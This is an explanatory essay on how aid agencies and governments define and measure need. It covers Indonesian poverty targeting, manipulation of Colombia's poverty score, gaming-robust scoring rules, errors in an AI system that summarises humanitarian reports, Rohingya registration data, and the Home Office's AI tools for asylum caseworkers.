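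The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were planning to build better measures of health into a later version.

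### What Indonesian villagers meant by poverty

Governments that give money to the poor often have no reliable record of people's incomes. They can estimate poverty from visible possessions or ask the neighbours, but the two methods may not be measuring the same thing. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared them in an experiment run with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each. Chosen households received a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage.

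The researchers assigned each neighbourhood at random to one of three methods:

- In 209 neighbourhoods, officials went from door to door recording 49 indicators, such as the type of roof, ownership of a motorbike and the education of the head of the household. A formula turned these into a poverty score that estimated how much the household consumed per person.
- In 214 neighbourhoods, residents ranked every household at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best off, and residents decided where to place a card for each household.
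- In 217 neighbourhoods, residents did the same ranking, but officials then calculated scores for the households at the poor end and used the scores to make the final list.

Before any of this, an independent company surveyed a sample of households about their consumption. The researchers counted an error whenever a household consuming less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, missed the payment, or a household consuming more received it. The figures below for the ranking and the hybrid are the average under the score plus each method's estimated effect.

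| | Poverty score | Residents' ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints per comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Correlation with ranking by consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

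By the government's measure, the score was slightly better, by three percentage points. This difference was only marginally significant and came mostly from households near the poverty line. The residents did about as well as the score at finding the very poor. In simulations of a larger programme, the choice of method did not significantly affect the poverty rate.

The residents' extra errors do not appear to come from local leaders steering the money to their friends. To test this explanation, the researchers restricted half of the meetings to a few people whom the neighbourhood head had invited, and the error rate was the same as in open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were also about seven percentage points less likely to receive the money under the residents' ranking than under the score.

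Tiredness may explain part of the difference. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and the facilitators presented the households in random order. Residents judged the first households slightly more accurately than the score did, and later ones less accurately, though the estimate of this decline is imprecise.

The residents' ignorance of their neighbours' circumstances is a less likely explanation. Before the experiment, residents ranked their neighbours in private, and these rankings helped to predict consumption even after the researchers had accounted for everything in the score, so the residents knew things that the formula missed.

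The main evidence that residents meant something else by poverty is how they ranked households with the same consumption per person. They ranked widows' households about ten percentile points poorer. They ranked larger households as better off, presumably because people who live together can share costs. They also ranked households related to local leaders as better off, since these households could expect help in a bad year. Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents considered a household's earning power and vulnerability to misfortune, while the government considered its consumption. They cannot completely rule out that residents lacked some of the information in the score.

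What counts as an error therefore depends on what "poor" means. Suppose a widow consumes slightly more than the poverty line, and her neighbours put her on the list because one illness would ruin her. Her inclusion counts as an error in the experiment, but her neighbours consider her poor. The score also produced errors by the government's own standard, because its indicators explained only about half of the variation in consumption. Better indicators would reduce those errors, but they would not put the widow on the list.

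The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence about what people meant by need. People were just as satisfied when only the few who were invited had attended, so they may have liked knowing that the decision was made locally. But people in neighbourhoods that used the ranking also wanted fewer changes to the list, which suggests they agreed more with its contents.

The hybrid produced as many errors as the residents' ranking and satisfied fewer people. Its designers had hoped to combine local knowledge with a check on favouritism, but there was little favouritism. Residents made the shortlist using their own idea of poverty, and a formula based on the government's idea then selected households from it. Alatas and colleagues see no case for this version, though they suggest a programme might start with the score and let residents add very poor households it missed.

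### "Life-saving" and the case for written rules

International aid agencies face a similar choice on a much larger scale. As budgets fall, the United Nations is giving priority to 88 million people. Kapila (2026), a former UN coordinator in Sudan, compares that figure with an estimated 500 million in dire need. His total is more than twice the 239 million in the UN's own overview. The two totals may cover different places or kinds of hardship, so better counting alone might not reconcile them.

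In *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, published in The National, Kapila disputes that an algorithm could ration this aid more fairly than people do. The usual test is whether help is "life-saving", but he argues that the term "splinters into incompatible meanings around who to serve and how". Kapila does not list these meanings, but an agency could, for example, feed a child who will otherwise die this week, vaccinate a thousand children of whom several would otherwise die next year, or repair a well that will prevent deaths for a decade. All three save lives, but a limited budget may not pay for them all. Kapila considers choosing between such meanings a moral act and "impossible to code into an algorithm".

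He also warns that AI trained on past data will learn to give forgotten crises a low priority because donors neglected them before. This resembles the problem with the hospital algorithm, since past spending on a crisis reflects who received help as well as who needed it. Different training data or a different label could reduce that problem, but "life-saving" would still be ambiguous.

Kapila is right that the choice of meaning is moral, but once someone has made it, a programmer can code each meaning, as the three plans for the refugee camps showed. Kapila also concedes that aid workers already use severity scores and spreadsheets, which he calls "a kind of AI run by hand", so some meaning of "life-saving" already guides their decisions. Writing that meaning down as a rule has advantages over leaving it to each official's judgement.

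One benefit of a fixed rule is consistency, because it gives the same priority to any two people with the same recorded facts. Culyer calls it inequitable to treat people differently because of caprice or irrelevant characteristics. He cites large variations in how often doctors perform the same procedures, partly because of their personal preferences. He also describes a lingering tendency among some physicians to favour men of working age when they ration care, which, as far as he knows, no public policy endorses. To follow that practice under a written rule, a hospital would have to award points for being a man of working age and defend doing so.

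Outsiders can also inspect a written rule. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to a single label because they had the algorithm's objective, inputs and results. Human review had not solved the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The researchers interpret this as a small correction by doctors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

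Inspecting such algorithms requires access, however, and companies usually keep them secret. The researchers describe their own access as a rare opportunity. A rule that exists only in a company's code is consistent, but the patients it ranks cannot challenge its definition of need. Publishing the label would at least let them see what the hospital is looking for.

Written rules can also stop confident or well-connected people from getting ahead of others. Bradshaw imagines a council that wants to house elderly people. If it works through its waiting list, homes go to those who are articulate, energetic and knowledgeable enough to get on it. He proposes that a researcher count how many people fall into each combination of the four kinds of need. The council would then have to decide, and state openly, which combinations to serve first. It might put people in poor housing who have never applied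 ahead of applicants whose present homes already meet its standards. Clayton (1983), in *Social Need Revisited*, later assessed the taxonomy for a real decision about sheltered housing and found fundamental problems both with Bradshaw's approach and with using a term such as "need" to make policy.

A rule applied consistently also repeats the same omissions in every case. Alatas and colleagues give the example of a family with a large house that becomes poor when one of its members falls ill and cannot work. The poverty score still includes the house, while the neighbours can see what has happened. Kapila tells of an elderly man in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh who lost his aid because he could not update his biometric data, and who could not reach anyone with the power to restore it. This was an administrative error with no means of appeal, rather than a dispute over what need means.

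A formula also doesn't guarantee that people will accept the result. Indonesia's national cash programme selected households using neighbourhood leaders' suggestions and a poverty score. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–06 the programme missed 47% of the poor and sent 45% of its money to people who were not poor. When the government renewed the programme in 2008, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part amid protests over the lists.

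The experiment's finding that leaders did not favour their relatives weakens the case for formulas in those neighbourhoods, but the payment was small and came only once. Leaders might behave differently if a place on the list were worth a year's income. Alatas and colleagues also cite evidence that people have learned to manipulate some formulas' poverty scores over time.

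## Political manipulation and compromised data

Once a formula decides who receives aid, the people who supply its data have a reason to change them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of an Indonesian census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% in order to look poorer.

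An official or a warring party can falsify the answers of a whole district, whereas a household can falsify only its own. An honest count can correct a false figure, such as the inflated casualty numbers in Li's example, but it cannot settle a dispute over what the figure should measure.

### Which false figures pay off

How an agency interprets need determines which figures are worth falsifying. In the earlier example of three camps, the agency had 600 treatments for 1,200 patients. Suppose officials in Camp B, which has 300 of those patients, send in one false figure. The table shows how many treatments Camp B would then receive.

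| Camp B's report | Most deaths averted | Equal chance | Highest risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest figures | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 600 cases instead of 300 | 0 | **240** | 0 |
| 25% risk of death without treatment instead of 10% | 0 | 150 | **300** |
| 0.12 deaths averted per treatment instead of 0.08 | **300** | 150 | 0 |

Each false figure works under only one reading of the agency's goal. Inflating Camp B's case count is useless if the agency wants to avert the most deaths, because the whole stock still goes to Camp A. But if the agency wants to give every patient an equal chance of treatment, the same inflation gives Camp B's patients an 80% chance and everyone else 40%.

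An agency that announces its reading therefore also tells the camps which figure to exaggerate, so it should audit that figure first. A successful audit would bring the agency back to the table's row for honest data, but it would still have to choose a column.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia's government began scoring families to decide who qualified for social programmes, mainly subsidised health insurance. The score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and combined answers about housing, utilities, education and family members, including their income. The usual cut-off for urban families was 47. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality did its own interviews and processed the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994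 to 2003.

At first, local politicians took advantage of the timing of interviews. Many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

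Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a benefit to gain, and found no cliff. The formula itself does not produce one, because the number of answer combinations that lead to each score, out of about 16 billion in total, changes smoothly around 47. Municipalities also did not switch to interviewing poorer neighbourhoods.

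The records also contain clues about who cheated. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so the cheats had generally changed the answers rather than typing in a lower total. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. According to anecdotes, some families hid their belongings or borrowed children, but such lies cannot explain 45,000 matching forms.

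To explain the timing, Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes by lowering scores. In simplified form, the share of people above the line whose scores the mayor lowers is

p = K × b × (1 − F) / c.

Here b is the value of the programme to a voter, F is the share of people who already qualify, and c reflects the effort and risks of cheating, including getting caught. K is larger when the election is closer and when holding office is worth more. Releasing the formula lowered c, because officials could then see which answers would bring a family's score under 47. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another post later.

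The election results fit the model, though the effect is modest. Where the winner's lead in the previous election was about 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) narrower, the cliff was 0.18 standard deviations larger. This link appeared in the six months before an election, but not in the six months before that or in the same months a year earlier. The cliff was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which Camacho and Conover treat as only suggestive evidence that scrutiny helps.

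They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equivalent to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost came to about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Better measurement can fix much of this. Independent interviewers could revisit a sample of the 45,000 people to find out how they really live. For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire, kept the new formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities.

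Camacho and Conover also ask whether the cheating did any harm. It took money from the poor if officials lowered the scores of people with political connections, but if those people were in need, the cheating did some good and the formula was at fault. Checking the answers would not fully settle which it was, because the government had designed the score to measure long-term living conditions rather than temporary losses of income. Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999, and a worker who lost a job that year might still have had a solid house and enough schooling to score 50. A clerk who changed the answers to produce a 46 would have falsified the record, but the family might still have needed the insurance.

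Officials can also influence who gets aid without changing a formula. In June 2023 the US Agency for International Development and the UN's World Food Programme suspended food aid across Ethiopia after finding that large amounts were not reaching the intended recipients. Local officials had played a large part in choosing those recipients, and the agencies took more control of registration before they resumed general distributions. Checking names and tracking sacks of wheat can establish whether a family on the list exists and received its food, but whoever writes the criteria still has to decide whether a displaced family should come before a farmer whose harvest failed.

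### Propaganda in a situation report

Aid agencies also rely on written reports, which AI systems increasingly summarise for them. One such system, GANNET SituationHub, was developed by the organisation Data Friendly Space and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model summarises them. People choose the sources for the collection. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes what went wrong when the system covered Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. They write on behalf of Data Friendly Space, so the developer chose which failures to report, and they give no figures for how often such errors occur or how many of them reviewers miss.

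After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, SituationHub automatically took in government propaganda from the media. The propaganda was worded and laid out like genuine crisis updates, and the system could not distinguish between them. It had already reached the system's analytical output when the Myanmar Information Management Unit spotted it during a manual review. Staff at Data Friendly Space then overrode the system and excluded the material from the analysis meant for aid decisions.

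A simpler error had a similar effect. The system cited a UNICEF report but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon, because it had imported and labelled the files incorrectly. This was purely a measurement problem, and correct labels would solve it.

Correct labels would solve only part of the propaganda problem. With them, an analyst could know that a bulletin came from the government and use other reports to help check its claims. But suppose the bulletin gives an accurate list of collapsed bridges and a false account of who is delivering aid. An analyst who wants sources with accurate facts might keep the list, while one who wants sources independent of the parties to the conflict would leave out the whole bulletin. They could agree on which sentences are true and still disagree about whether the source is "credible".

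In the Palestinian territories, the system repeatedly combined information from Gaza and the West Bank as if they were one situation. Gaza was in an acute emergency, while the West Bank had different problems. The combined analysis therefore understated how bad conditions were in Gaza and misdescribed what people in the West Bank needed. The developers reconfigured the system to analyse information by governorate, the administrative district used in both territories.

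The system also repeated politically loaded terms from its sources. Some sources wrote "occupation forces" and others "Israeli military", and the same event could be "deliberate targeting" or "military operations". Sources aligned with one side used terms such as "resistance fighters" and "martyrs". Analysts edited the wording by hand before publication, and the technical team later changed the system's instructions and its selection of sources. Analysts corrected isolated mistakes as they arose and recorded recurring ones so that the technical team could look for the cause. Data Friendly Space also gives higher-stakes outputs more human review.

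### Boundaries and words

Merging two territories can mislead readers even when every figure is correct. Suppose an agency has food for only one area and wants to send it where hunger is worst. These numbers are invented:

| Area | Population | Share short of food | People short of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, hill district | 100,000 | **60%** | 60,000 |
| North, valley district | 300,000 | 20% | 60,000 |
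| North as a whole | 400,000 | 30% | **120,000** |
| South | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 |

If the agency compares the two regions by the share of people short of food, the South comes first. If it treats the northern districts separately, the hill district comes first, and if it compares the regions by the number of people affected, the North comes first. All three rankings come from the same accurate data, so the agency could not choose between them by running a better survey.

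The best unit depends on what the agency wants to compare and what it can do about the result. If its trucks can reach the hill district separately, averaging that district with the valley hides a difference the agency could act on. Smaller units can also hide differences, since a governorate can contain both a well-supplied town and a besieged village. A unit that suits a food planner may not suit a diplomat, who may have legal reasons to treat Gaza and the West Bank as one territory. Mahanta and Johnson call the level of detail an ethical parameter as well as a technical one, because it "determines whose needs become visible".

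The disputed terms depend on fact and meaning to different degrees. "Occupation forces" and "Israeli military" can refer to the same soldiers, and the choice between them depends largely on a legal and political view of why the soldiers are there. "Deliberate targeting" makes a claim about intent that orders or recorded conversations might support or disprove. Replacing it with "military operations" may make a report sound more neutral, but it removes a claim that someone could investigate.

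Data Friendly Space and aid workers in the territories decided that the system would not name certain organisations. This policy protects staff and helps aid workers keep their access and their relations with the authorities in control. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that it makes the reports less accurate, and that no algorithm can resolve the conflict between avoiding harm and reporting the truth. A later reader, human or machine, who does not know about the policy may take a missing name as a sign that the organisation was not involved.

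### When a district is silent

Missing figures cause similar confusion. A district that sends no requests for food may have no shortage, or it may have no working phones, no road a survey team can use, or residents who are afraid to ask.

How much an agency can learn from silence depends on how freely people can report. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that a district is in severe need, and that a district without severe need stays silent 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of severe need after hearing nothing is

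P(need | silence) = 0.4 × s / (0.4 × s + 0.6 × 0.9),

where s is the chance that a district in severe need stays silent. If people can report freely and s is 30%, silence lowers the chance of severe need from 40% to about 18%. If roadblocks and fear raise s to 90%, the chance stays at 40%, so the silence reveals nothing. Software that records a missing figure as zero treats the two districts alike, as places without any need.

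Reports tend to be missing for reasons connected with need. Haas, who studies data protection at Maastricht University, writes in a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross that repression, conflict and collapsed infrastructure often make data unavailable or out of date. The data that exist may cluster in places that attract journalists or donors, which can lead a model to neglect forgotten crises, as Kapila warned. Haas also notes that FEWS NET, an important early-warning system for hunger, is in doubt because of the funding crisis, which could leave crises undetected now and give future models worse training data.

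Better measurement can often narrow down the cause of the silence. An agency can check whether the phone network is working, look at satellite images of the fields or talk to people who have recently left. But collecting more data can expose the people it describes to new risks, and Haas points out that data protection rules generally require humanitarian organisations to collect no more than they need. If officials could use a list of applicants to find members of a minority, people may be safer if no list exists.

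Even a completed survey can conceal need. Vinck and Pham, who co-founded the widely used humanitarian survey platform KoboToolbox, write in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* that trust, fear, language and power all affect what people say. A woman may tell an interviewer that her family has enough to eat because it is true, or because a militia member is standing nearby and she is afraid to say otherwise.

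Vinck and Pham also warn against filling the gap by asking a language model how a community would probably respond. They call this a substitution because it gives institutions a cheaper replacement for listening and leaves the people concerned without a say. A model could suggest questions for interviewers, but its simulated answers for a silent district contain no new information from the people there.

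The meaning of the silence also depends on how the agency defines need. Under Bradshaw's "expressed need", which counts only people who ask for help, a district with no requests correctly scores zero. Under "felt need", its score is unknown because nobody has heard from the residents. The agency also has to decide how to treat a need that is likely but unconfirmed. If it sends food only where staff have verified a shortage, it will favour districts that staff can enter. If it goes by the estimated chance of severe need, it could send food to a closed district that turns out not to need it.

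### Scoring rules that expect gaming

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, propose a technical defence against people who change their behaviour to get a better score. A standard scoring rule assumes people will keep behaving as they did when researchers collected the data. The rule in this paper predicts how each person will respond to it and accounts for that response.

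Suppose a rule pays β cents for each additional phone call. Someone who makes d extra calls gains βd, but also spends time and effort, which the model represents as ½cd². The gain minus the cost is greatest when d = β/c, so people change their behaviour more when the reward is high or the behaviour is easy to change. With several behaviours, x becomes a list and C a table of costs, and a person's behaviour moves from x to x + C⁻¹β. The method then chooses the payments that minimise

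E[(y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²],

where y is the amount the person should receive, α is a fixed payment and β′ multiplies each behaviour by its payment and adds up the results. A standard method minimises the same expression without C⁻¹β.

If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, adjusting the rule's α could cancel out the effect. But some people are better at gaming the rule than others, so a high score may reflect that skill rather than the characteristic the rule is meant to identify. The method therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

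Björkegren and colleagues tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how they used their phones, first without incentives and then with payments for single behaviours, such as making calls or sending texts. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change, with texts easy to manipulate and calls harder. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

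In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. With the estimated costs, the formula d = β/c predicts about 1.3 extra calls and 11 fewer texts a week for a participant of ordinary gaming ability. The new rule added 0.542 cents per call, deducted only 0.107 cents per text, and made a separate deduction for evening texts.

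Some participants knew only what the app was meant to predict. Others received the formula in plain language and could use sliders to calculate their pay, according to an online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app rounded the numbers. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across all characteristics.

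| Rule | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to withstand gaming | $3.71 | **$4.13** |

Revealing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the new rule was revealed instead, the error was only 9% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The difference between the two revealed rules is unlikely to be due to chance across all the characteristics, but it could be for income alone. Neither rule was accurate. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment, which was less than $4.

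The method reduces the drawbacks of letting people see how an algorithm scores them. Colombia's government kept its second formula secret, but people can work out secret rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

The method offers little protection against the kind of cheating that happened in Colombia, because it relies on some behaviours being harder to change than others. A clerk with access to the database can change a family's recorded schooling as easily as its recorded water supply, so no answer is hard to fake. Independent interviews and checks for copied forms would help more.

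The method also requires y, the amount each person should receive, for the people whose data train the rule. In Nairobi, the researchers surveyed participants' incomes before offering any rewards. A poverty programme would first have to decide whether y should reflect a household's consumption, as the Indonesian government's score did, or the neighbours' judgement of who is poor. The method could protect either definition from gaming.

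Squaring the error adds another judgement, because it makes overpaying someone by $5 as bad as underpaying them by $5. An agency that thinks it is much worse to leave out a starving family than to include a comfortable one would need a different formula, even if it knew everyone's income and could prevent all cheating.

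## Persecuted groups in aid and asylum decisions

Persecution makes it harder to decide what counts as need, even when nobody has falsified the figures. It can leave a group in worse health than one would infer from the number of patients, and it can make counting dangerous. In asylum cases, the meaning of "persecution" is itself contested, because an applicant's protection depends on how officials and judges interpret the word.

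### What impartiality requires

Devidal (2024), in *Lost in digital translation*, lists impartiality as one of the four principles of humanitarian action, alongside humanity, neutrality and independence. The Red Cross movement adopted the best-known definition of impartiality in 1965. It requires that aid workers not discriminate by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion, that they be guided by need alone, and that they put the most urgent cases of distress first.

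Li suggests that sending only 10% of the supplies to Camp C, where the persecuted minority lives, may violate impartiality, but giving the camp more might too.

The case against favouring Camp C rests on the ban on discrimination. If a patient in Camp A has the same illness and the same risk of dying as one in Camp C, the ban forbids the agency from preferring the second patient because of ethnicity. Favouring Camp C could also lead officials or armed groups to block the agency's trucks. In many conflicts several groups believe they are the persecuted ones, and an agency that ranks their grievances may seem to take sides.

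The argument for giving Camp C more is that a case count leaves out the harm persecution has already done to its residents. People who expect abuse at a clinic stay away from it, so the count is too low. Years without enough food or medical care may have left residents less able to survive the disease. Unlike patients in the other camps, they may also be unable to travel to a hospital or buy medicine elsewhere.

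In a hypothetical example, Camps A, B and C record 600, 300 and 100 cases respectively. An untreated patient in Camp A or B has a 5% risk of death. In Camp C, malnutrition has doubled that risk to 10%, and fear keeps half the patients away from the clinic.

| What the agency counts | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C | Camp C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 600 | 300 | 100 | 10% |
| Actual cases | 600 | 300 | 200 | 18% |
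| Expected deaths without treatment | 30 | 15 | 20 | **31%** |

Finding the missing patients corrects an error, but counting expected deaths instead of cases changes what "need" means, from being ill to being likely to die. Neither step uses anyone's ethnicity, so the agency could triple Camp C's share while applying the same rule to every patient.

Much of the case for Camp C is therefore compatible with the ban on discrimination, but the two sides may still disagree about whether persecution gives people a claim beyond its effects on their health. Some would send more to people a government has deliberately deprived, partly to avoid adding to the deprivation. Others would leave redress to courts and send medicine to the sick. The Red Cross wording does not resolve this, because "distress" could include fear as well as illness.

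### When a register is dangerous

Governments sometimes leave a persecuted group out of their records. Myanmar's 2014 census missed an estimated 1.09 million people in Rakhine State, most of them Rohingya, a mainly Muslim ethnic group. The government had refused to let them register as Rohingya. It also excludes them from its list of 135 recognised ethnic groups and effectively denies them citizenship.

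More than 800,000 Rohingya have fled to Bangladesh or been expelled there since 2016. In 2018 Bangladesh and UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, began jointly registering them. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card" that gave access to food, health care and other aid. Officials recorded family details and places of origin, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans.

Bangladesh then used data from the exercise to ask Myanmar which refugees it would take back. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names, with thumbprint images and other data, between 2018 and 2021. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

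Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. All but one said that staff had told them they had to register to get aid, and had not mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar. One of them learned from his receipt, after leaving the centre, that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who had been asked for consent thought he would not get the registration card if he refused.

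Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all of them went into hiding in other camps. One man had also heard that he was on a Myanmar list of suspected militants, and feared his clearance was a trap.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* quotes its reply that staff had "separately and expressly asked" refugees about sharing data with Myanmar, and that families who refused could still register and receive the same services. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the records helped protect the refugees' right to return, since most had no official papers showing they came from Myanmar. It said it had carried out several risk assessments, though not a "full-fledged" data protection assessment. It also said it had monitored the effects and found no harm to refugees, but accepted that some people might have benefited from a fuller explanation.

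Part of this dispute is about facts, and a recording of each registration would show whether staff asked the question. The 24 interviews cannot show how many of the 830,000 people consented, especially because so many of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed were on the return list. But UNHCR and Human Rights Watch could watch the same recording and still disagree about whether people can consent freely at the desk where they collect their ration cards. They could also disagree about harm, because Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return by the time of the report, but 21 people had left their homes out of fear that it would.

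Circumstances have changed since officials collected the data. In February 2021 Myanmar's military, which had driven out most of the refugees, seized power. In April 2025 Bangladesh announced that Myanmar had confirmed about 180,000 people from the lists as eligible to return. UNHCR and Bangladesh have also revised how they handle refugees' data. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* describes registration as a joint exercise and reminds refugees of their duty to provide accurate information. A refugee who expects the information to reach Myanmar has a strong reason to avoid registering or to give a false village.

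The earlier calculation of the value of information for the survey of Camp A assumes that nobody else will act on the results. Under that assumption, the value cannot fall below zero if the survey is free, because the agency can ignore the results. Decision theory usually treats extra information as harmless for this reason.

Suppose an agency could register all 2,000 members of a persecuted minority by name, which would help it to treat them and avert four deaths. There is a 5% chance that their persecutors will get hold of the register, and if they do, they will kill one in twenty of the people on it. The expected cost is

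2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 5 deaths,

so the register does more harm than good. Registering only half the group would avert two deaths and cause 2.5, which means that completing the register increases the expected net loss from half a death to one. If the chance of a leak were 2%, the full register would cause two deaths and avert four.

Those numbers are invented, but they show why an agency cannot judge a dataset by its accuracy alone. The agency may also not need a list of names, since it could estimate the camp's population from the number of shelters and send medicine for that many people. Where names are necessary, Human Rights Watch recommends keeping aid data strictly separate from repatriation data.

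### The word the treaty leaves undefined

Asylum applicants usually have to tell a government exactly who they are and what they fear. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The Convention does not define persecution. Legal scholars generally think its drafters left the word open deliberately, so that it could cover forms of mistreatment they had not foreseen.

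Whether a fear is "well-founded" is largely a question of probability. The danger does not have to be more likely than not. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court reasoned that even a one-in-ten chance of being shot or tortured could be enough. More evidence about a country's police can improve the estimate of that chance.

Whether the expected treatment counts as "persecution" is a question about meaning, which adjudicators answer using guidance, legislation and earlier judgments. UNHCR's handbook for deciding refugee status says that persecution has no universally accepted definition. It always treats a threat to life or freedom for one of the Convention's reasons as persecution, and it also counts other serious violations of human rights. Lesser measures, such as being shut out of jobs and schools, can add up to persecution under the handbook. Britain wrote a similar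 test into law in 2022, which requires either a severe violation of a basic human right or an accumulation of measures with a comparable effect, but decision-makers still have to judge what is "severe".

Courts sometimes choose one reading, which then binds everyone below them. In *HJ (Iran)*, decided in July 2010, the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of two gay men, one from Iran and one from Cameroon. It rejected the lower courts' test, which asked whether the men could reasonably be expected to tolerate living discreetly in their home countries. Under the Supreme Court's test, a gay man is a refugee if he would be persecuted for living openly and would hide his sexuality because he feared that, but not if he would hide it only for other reasons, such as not wanting to upset his parents.

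The old and new tests can lead to different decisions about the same man even when nobody disputes the forecast. Suppose he has a 2% chance of being attacked or imprisoned if he hides his sexuality and a 40% chance if he does not, and everyone agrees that fear would make him hide it. An official could refuse him asylum under the old test because he would probably be safe, but he qualifies under the new one.

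### Britain's AI tools for caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI for earlier stages of the asylum process. Its caseworkers interview each applicant, decide how much of the account to believe, read about conditions in the applicant's country and judge the claim. One AI tool summarises the interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer. Another searches the government's country reports and summarises what it finds.

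The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. Some caseworkers used a tool while others worked as usual, and both groups logged their cases.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers using the tool / comparison group | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
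| Cases logged | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Surveyed users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office had chosen units that were available rather than typical.

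Specialists checked every interview summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 users answered a survey, and about six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Assessors checked a sample of the resulting decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. That is mildly reassuring about good summaries, but it is little evidence about the effect of bad ones, because the specialists had already removed those.

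The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers by July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. As of October 2026, the Home Office had not published a follow-up to the pilot evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

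Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, obtained some results from the rollout through MPs and freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first check. The specialists checked 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed, or 15% of the whole sample. The campaigners estimate that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in those months, so the checks covered roughly 0.3% of them.

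Both failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standards may have differed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's description of the new marking scheme. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Assessors also score its relevance, including whether it leaves out the most important facts, but it cannot fail for a low relevance score.

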